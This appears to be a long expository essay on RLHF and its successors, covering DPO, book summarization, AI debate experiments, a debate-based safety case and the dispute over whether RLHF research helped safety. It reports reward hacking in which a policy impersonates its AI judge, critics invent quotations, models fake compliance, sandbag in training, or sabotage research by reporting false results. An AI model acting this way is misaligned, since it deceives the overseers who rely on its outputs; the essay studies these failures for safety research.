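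InstructGPT beat a model trained only on the demonstrations from step 1 in 73% of cases. Demonstrations alone were therefore not enough to match it, but this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from reinforcement learning. Separating the two requires testing a method that uses comparisons without reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

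Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supplied such a method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used to check how well PPO was doing. That formula gives the best policy for a known reward. The Stanford group turned it around to give the reward for which a known policy is best:

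$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As before, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the reference model from which training starts, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every text the model could write, which would take far too much computation.

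But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written in terms of the policy alone:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}, \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\rho(y_i \mid x)}$$

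The loss is the same as for a reward model, but engineers can now lower it by adjusting the policy itself.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both scores are 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the other. When the preferred summary is about 150 times as likely as under the reference model and the other about 150 times less likely, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31, the same as for the two video clips that scored 2 and 1. Over a summary of 75 tokens, a factor of 150 comes to only about 7% per token.

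The size of each adjustment is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the wrong choice, 0.27 in this example, so pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. Ziegler's team tried to combine the two in one network in 2019 but failed. DPO can do it because it has only one training task. It also keeps the KL penalty, through $\beta$ and the reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to build than RLHF and more stable in training.

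The Stanford group tested DPO on three tasks, two of them close to OpenAI's:

- **Film reviews.** The model had to continue a review positively, and a sentiment classifier supplied synthetic comparisons. At every distance from the reference model, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, including PPO with direct access to the classifier's score.
- **Reddit summaries.** Both methods used the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project and a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the posters' own 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, in 272 responses.
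- **Dialogue.** The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat an untrained one. They compared DPO instead with choosing the best of 128 answers according to a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better.

The win on summarization is modest, and the PPO baselines may not have been as strong as possible. Reinforcement learning has many settings that can go wrong, and the failed dialogue model suggests how easily that happens. The results suggest that for a fixed set of comparisons and models of up to 6 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no advantage that justified the trouble. Rafailov and colleagues did not test larger models.

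DPO also gives up the main saving of the 2017 method, in which the reward model scored far more behaviour than people had judged. A DPO policy writes nothing during training and learns only from the texts in the dataset, so it cannot use prompts without labels, such as the 31,000 in InstructGPT's third step. The loss is not obviously serious, because on news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons, compared with 26% for PPO's. In 2023 it was not yet known whether DPO leads to its own kind of reward hacking. Its performance in the dialogue test dipped slightly late in training, and the researchers wondered whether that was an early sign.

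### Feedback that is not a comparison

DPO needs pairs of answers in which one is better. Developers often have something else, such as a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Reinforcement learning can use the program's result directly as the reward, often without a KL penalty, and without needing the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model or a labeler.

A developer could still use DPO here by pairing right answers with wrong ones, much as the Stanford group made pairs with its sentiment classifier. But the pairs would contain the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and the policy would make different mistakes as it improved, so the developer would have to collect new pairs. The Atari agents of 2017 had the same problem when all their labels came from random play.

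The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the environment responds to the policy's actions. In the GPT-2 tasks, each episode ended after the policy wrote one text. In the dialogue work of 2019, a person replied, and the chatbot's next message had to take the reply into account. Jaques and colleagues therefore had to estimate the value of a message partly from what the person would say next and how the conversation would then go. This is the usual control-task problem of assigning credit over many steps. An AI agent that operates a computer faces it too, since the result of one command determines which command makes sense next, and the agent may learn only at the end whether it succeeded.

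Reward hacking also returns in a form familiar from control tasks. The chatbot that asked a question every turn collected a small, easy reward again and again, much like the boat in Coast Runners. The copying summarizer instead produced a single kind of output that labelers happened to like. The exploration problem from control does not return, because an agent that starts from a pretrained model already takes roughly sensible steps. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge moved at random and found almost nothing to learn from.

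People could also compare whole runs of such an agent and train it on the comparisons with DPO, but judging whole runs is slow, a problem the 2017 researchers had avoided by cutting runs into clips.

### What control contributed

Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as combining work on training language models by reinforcement learning with work on learning from human preferences in general. One could argue that only the comparison formula mattered, since Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, language researchers had been using reinforcement learning with automatic scores since about 2015, and DPO reaches similar results without a reward model or an agent. Böhm and colleagues relate their method to inverse reinforcement learning and the translation studies, which suggests that the idea of a learned reward for text had more than one source.

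But the comparison formula was not essential either. Ratings worked better than comparisons in the Heidelberg experiment, and the 2019 chatbots learned without any explicit judgments.

The stronger argument for control is the KL penalty, which the 2017 system did not have. Jaques and colleagues describe it as part of KL-control, a branch of optimal control theory, and relate it to TRPO, the algorithm that trained the simulated robots. The formula for the best policy comes from the same theory. The Stanford group rearranged that formula to produce DPO, which removes the reinforcement-learning algorithm but keeps the objective it maximized.

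The translation and summarization studies did not depend on the Atari and robot experiments, except that Kreutzer's group took its method of training on comparisons from the 2017 paper. Without that paper, some group would probably still have fine-tuned a pretrained language model on human judgments within a few years. OpenAI did so early because its researchers had already built a system with a reward model and knew from the Atari games how it tended to fail.

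## Did the reasons for moving to language hold up?

OpenAI's researchers expected people to supervise capable AI systems through language, and they were right. They also expected unaided human judgment to fail eventually. Evidence on this has grown since 2021, but much of it comes from experiments in which an AI model takes the place of the human judge.

### Language as the setting for general AI

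Lambert describes how language models went in a few years from academic experiments studied on benchmarks to a general-purpose technology, with RLHF at the core of the change. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and a colleague worked out how a company might supervise a slightly superhuman system, which they imagined would start as a language model trained to predict the next token.

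The safety researchers predicted this development more than they caused it. Under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter noted that Google researchers doing ordinary language work introduced the transformer, and that Radford's generative pretraining at OpenAI was unrelated to alignment.

Christiano's 2016 essay was less accurate about the route, because he expected engineers to produce superhuman systems by reinforcement learning, but pretraining on text came first. DeepMind's 2018 picture of an agent acting in an environment has held up fairly well. In the 2025 sketch, one copy of the system only answers questions, while another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection.

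### Models that learn to please their judges

The researchers had warned in 2018 that a system trained to earn good ratings might learn only to appear to deserve them. The copied summaries of 2019 were a mild example. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model used four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

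After RLHF, more than 80% of the responses got the evaluators' top mark, which the researchers report as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became much more common on a benchmark called Marketplace.

InstructGPT, by contrast, had improved on one measure. It made up information less often than GPT-3 when it had to answer from a supplied text. Labelers can check such answers against the text, so the result fits the 2018 argument that feedback fails where the judge can't check. But the two studies used different models and measures, so this explanation is only plausible.

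*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports a null result on models that fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that sound harmful but don't work. It compares six public models, some trained only on demonstrations and some also trained with DPO. The demonstration-only models faked compliance slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and faking compliance isn't the same as flattering a judge.

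The most precise measurements come from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human labeler. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for evaluation.

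Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and to use authoritative language or declare the problem flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

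Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions, the kind of judgment the 2017 method relies on. The policy learned to fool the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparisons may be easier for people to make consistently, but a judge can still make the same mistake repeatedly.

An AI judge has weaknesses that a person doesn't, so these rates are weak evidence about human judges. But Kenton and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found human feedback can also reward convincing answers that contain factual errors.

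### Summarizing whole books

The planned remedy was to have AI help the judge. OpenAI first tried this on a realistic language task in Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Ziegler and Stiennon worked on the project, and Christiano and Leike managed it. The paper came out in September 2021. Christiano's 2.5-times correction implies a date for an amplification prototype about half a year earlier.

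The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. The procedure was as follows:

1. Software cuts the book into sections, and a GPT-3 model summarises each one.
2. Software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
3. The process repeats until one summary is left.

At each level, labelers wrote example summaries, which the model learned to imitate, and then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The rest of the training followed the 2020 summarization project. At the higher levels, labelers read only the joined summaries. Judgments from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

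For the final test, two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote summaries and rated the other summaries on a seven-point scale. The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. On average, they were still significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

The recursive part worked less well than the basic method. Training on every level of the book was no better than training on the first 10 to 13 sections and the one summary that combines them. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor. DeepMind's researchers had left open in 2018 whether errors would grow or shrink along a chain of helpers. Here, errors at the lower levels accumulated on the way up, and each round of training changed the summaries that higher levels received.

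Some errors came from dividing the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. A model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. Labelers check a higher-level summary only against the summaries below it, so they would accept the proposal as accurate.

Wu and colleagues call their method a form of amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task. In the 2018 scheme, a person had to think of the right subquestions, whereas here a program cut the text into pieces. The project therefore showed that people can train a model on work they never see in full, but it didn't test the assumption that people can break down hard problems.

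### Debate between untrained debaters

By 2024, several groups had tried debate with real language models. According to Buhl and colleagues' summary of the evidence, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could read something hidden from the judge, but the benefit had not carried over to debates where the debaters and judge had much the same information.

The largest recent test with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which had 507 participants across five experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, debated in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement before and after reading one debate,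 and about half began with a false belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to pick the wrong account of American policy towards them.

For comparison, other participants had a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether true or false. This setup was meant to stand in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the answer. The table shows how often judges were right.

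| Judge and method | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% | No |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | No |

The human result supports the idea behind debate, since an opponent helped people correct themselves and a lone adviser did not. But people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

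Among participants who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that pool. A developer could train only on confident judgments, but would have to discard most of the labels.

Debate helped AI judges less. Four of five commercial models showed no significant change when they judged without planted beliefs, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate afterwards, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often. Carro and colleagues say the first result may challenge the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

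Other groups have tested AI judges with similar results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weak model graded a stronger model's answers, with or without a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues report that the debates helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *SLMJury* (2026), several small models acted as judges and debated whether an answer was correct. No group did better by discussing than its strongest member did alone. Voting hardly helped, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

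### Training models to debate

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. The 2018 proposal requires that training, though it also made Irving and colleagues nervous. Kenton and colleagues did train for winning, using one model as both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge read the solution and the critic's argument. If the solver's share of the judge's votes was 0.75, the critic's reward was 0.25.

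With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, while the model without one got worse. This second result is more useful because the tasks that need this kind of help have no answer key to show when to stop training.

Training didn't make the critic an honest adviser. In one version, its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded only objections, and it quibbled over ambiguous wording just as it did under adversarial instructions. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.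 They think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players.

They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its answers under fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the team rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was, and the critic learned only slowly. So the adversarial setup worked better as a check on the solver than as a way of teaching the judge the truth.

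This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can do what its inventors wanted, but it comes from mathematics, where answers are short and either right or wrong. The judge was also a model closely related to the one it judged. A person overseeing a much more capable system may fail in other ways.

### A safety case built on debate

The 2025 paper that Irving co-wrote describes what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for its own AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

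1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list ways to detect this but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

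In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a problem for the second claim, which is that a debater can make a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. The sketch relies on a new form of debate in which one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The rewards are meant to make such false arguments a losing strategy. The sketch doesn't cover questions where small changes in those probabilities would change the conclusion. The judges also have to be right often enough, and Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study whether they would be.

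Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They also leave out questions that involve value judgments, because they want questions on which people have less systematic bias. In 2019, one of the main reasons for moving to language was to convey complex human values. The most developed plan for using debate sets that goal aside for now and is limited to getting honest answers about research.

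*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in industries that have long used them. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write them as justifications after development. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which begins with the choice of setting and training method but concentrates on a single hazard.

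### Did the work help safety?

Christiano posted his defence of the research in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that a working basic method supplies parts for amplification and debate and also makes warnings more persuasive, because few people care that human feedback might fail if nobody has built it or seen the failure. He also argued that building it shows which other research is unnecessary. He thought that much earlier alignment work mattered only if learning from people took impractically many labels.

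Christiano also thought that others were certain to use human feedback sooner or later. A commenter replied that, if so, his work had made no difference, and that otherwise it had done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen earlier and in a different way, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits.

Oliver Habryka made the most detailed objection. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He doubted that someone else would have done the same soon, because no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

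Christiano thought the form of the product mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that the public could easily try, not an interface for developers. People had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and they would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

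Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting $10 billion against a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, or 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano then estimated that ChatGPT would bring AGI one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for the whole product, and Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF. Christiano guessed that all of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI would bring AGI a few days sooner.

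Experiments can settle one part of this, which is how much human feedback adds to supervised training. In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested this on summaries of single book sections with a 6-billion-parameter model. A policy trained on 5,000 written examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written examples. When they doubled both datasets, the policy trained partly on comparisons was significantly better. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as written examples. So Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well held for the smaller datasets but not for the larger ones.

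The commenters had less clear evidence. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, a successor of GPT-3, on outputs that people rated highly, and had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano considered the difference modest, but a user who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT much better. The newer model may also have differed in other ways.

In February 2023 Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which he thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. He understood that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF, which was another commenter's guess. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older supervised models did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones. If so, a company worried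 about its reputation would value RLHF more than average quality scores suggest.

Whether others would have done the work is harder to settle. Academic groups were already working on similar ideas, but Habryka was asking about companies with large models. No evidence can show when one of them would have acted, so the estimates in weeks are guesses.

Christiano called a different objection the most compelling. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF didn't do well with GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models, so researchers could have waited and studied methods suited to smaller models in the meantime. He had expected debate and the division of tasks to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and said he was wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude" in model size.

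The later evidence mostly supports this objection. The book project needed the largest GPT-3 model to produce a small share of good summaries, and debate training showed a clear benefit on a hard task only in 2026. The DeepMind team also used an AI judge with no human labels and no separate reward model, so it didn't need the 2019 system's components. The early work did give researchers experience of how policies exploit a judge, but it is hard to say how many years of head start that gave them.

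### Does preference training hide problems?

Another objection is that RLHF hides a model's problems without fixing them. A model that no longer does anything that looks bad may still do bad things that look fine. Developers may then feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of judges being misled. He also doubted that visible problems would push developers towards deep solutions, since they could remove most of the symptoms with cruder tricks. He thought holding RLHF back would only lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make the eventual change more abrupt. One commenter asked whether it would be better for everyone to decide at that point not to rush ahead.

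Kenton and colleagues' experiment is close to what Christiano had in mind. They gave the policy a weak judge, kept the correct answers to themselves and could watch the deception develop. *Machine Bullshit* also found an increase in misleading language by comparing a model before and after RLHF, using a measure separate from the evaluators' ratings. A company that looked only at those ratings would have seen the share of top marks rise by 48%.
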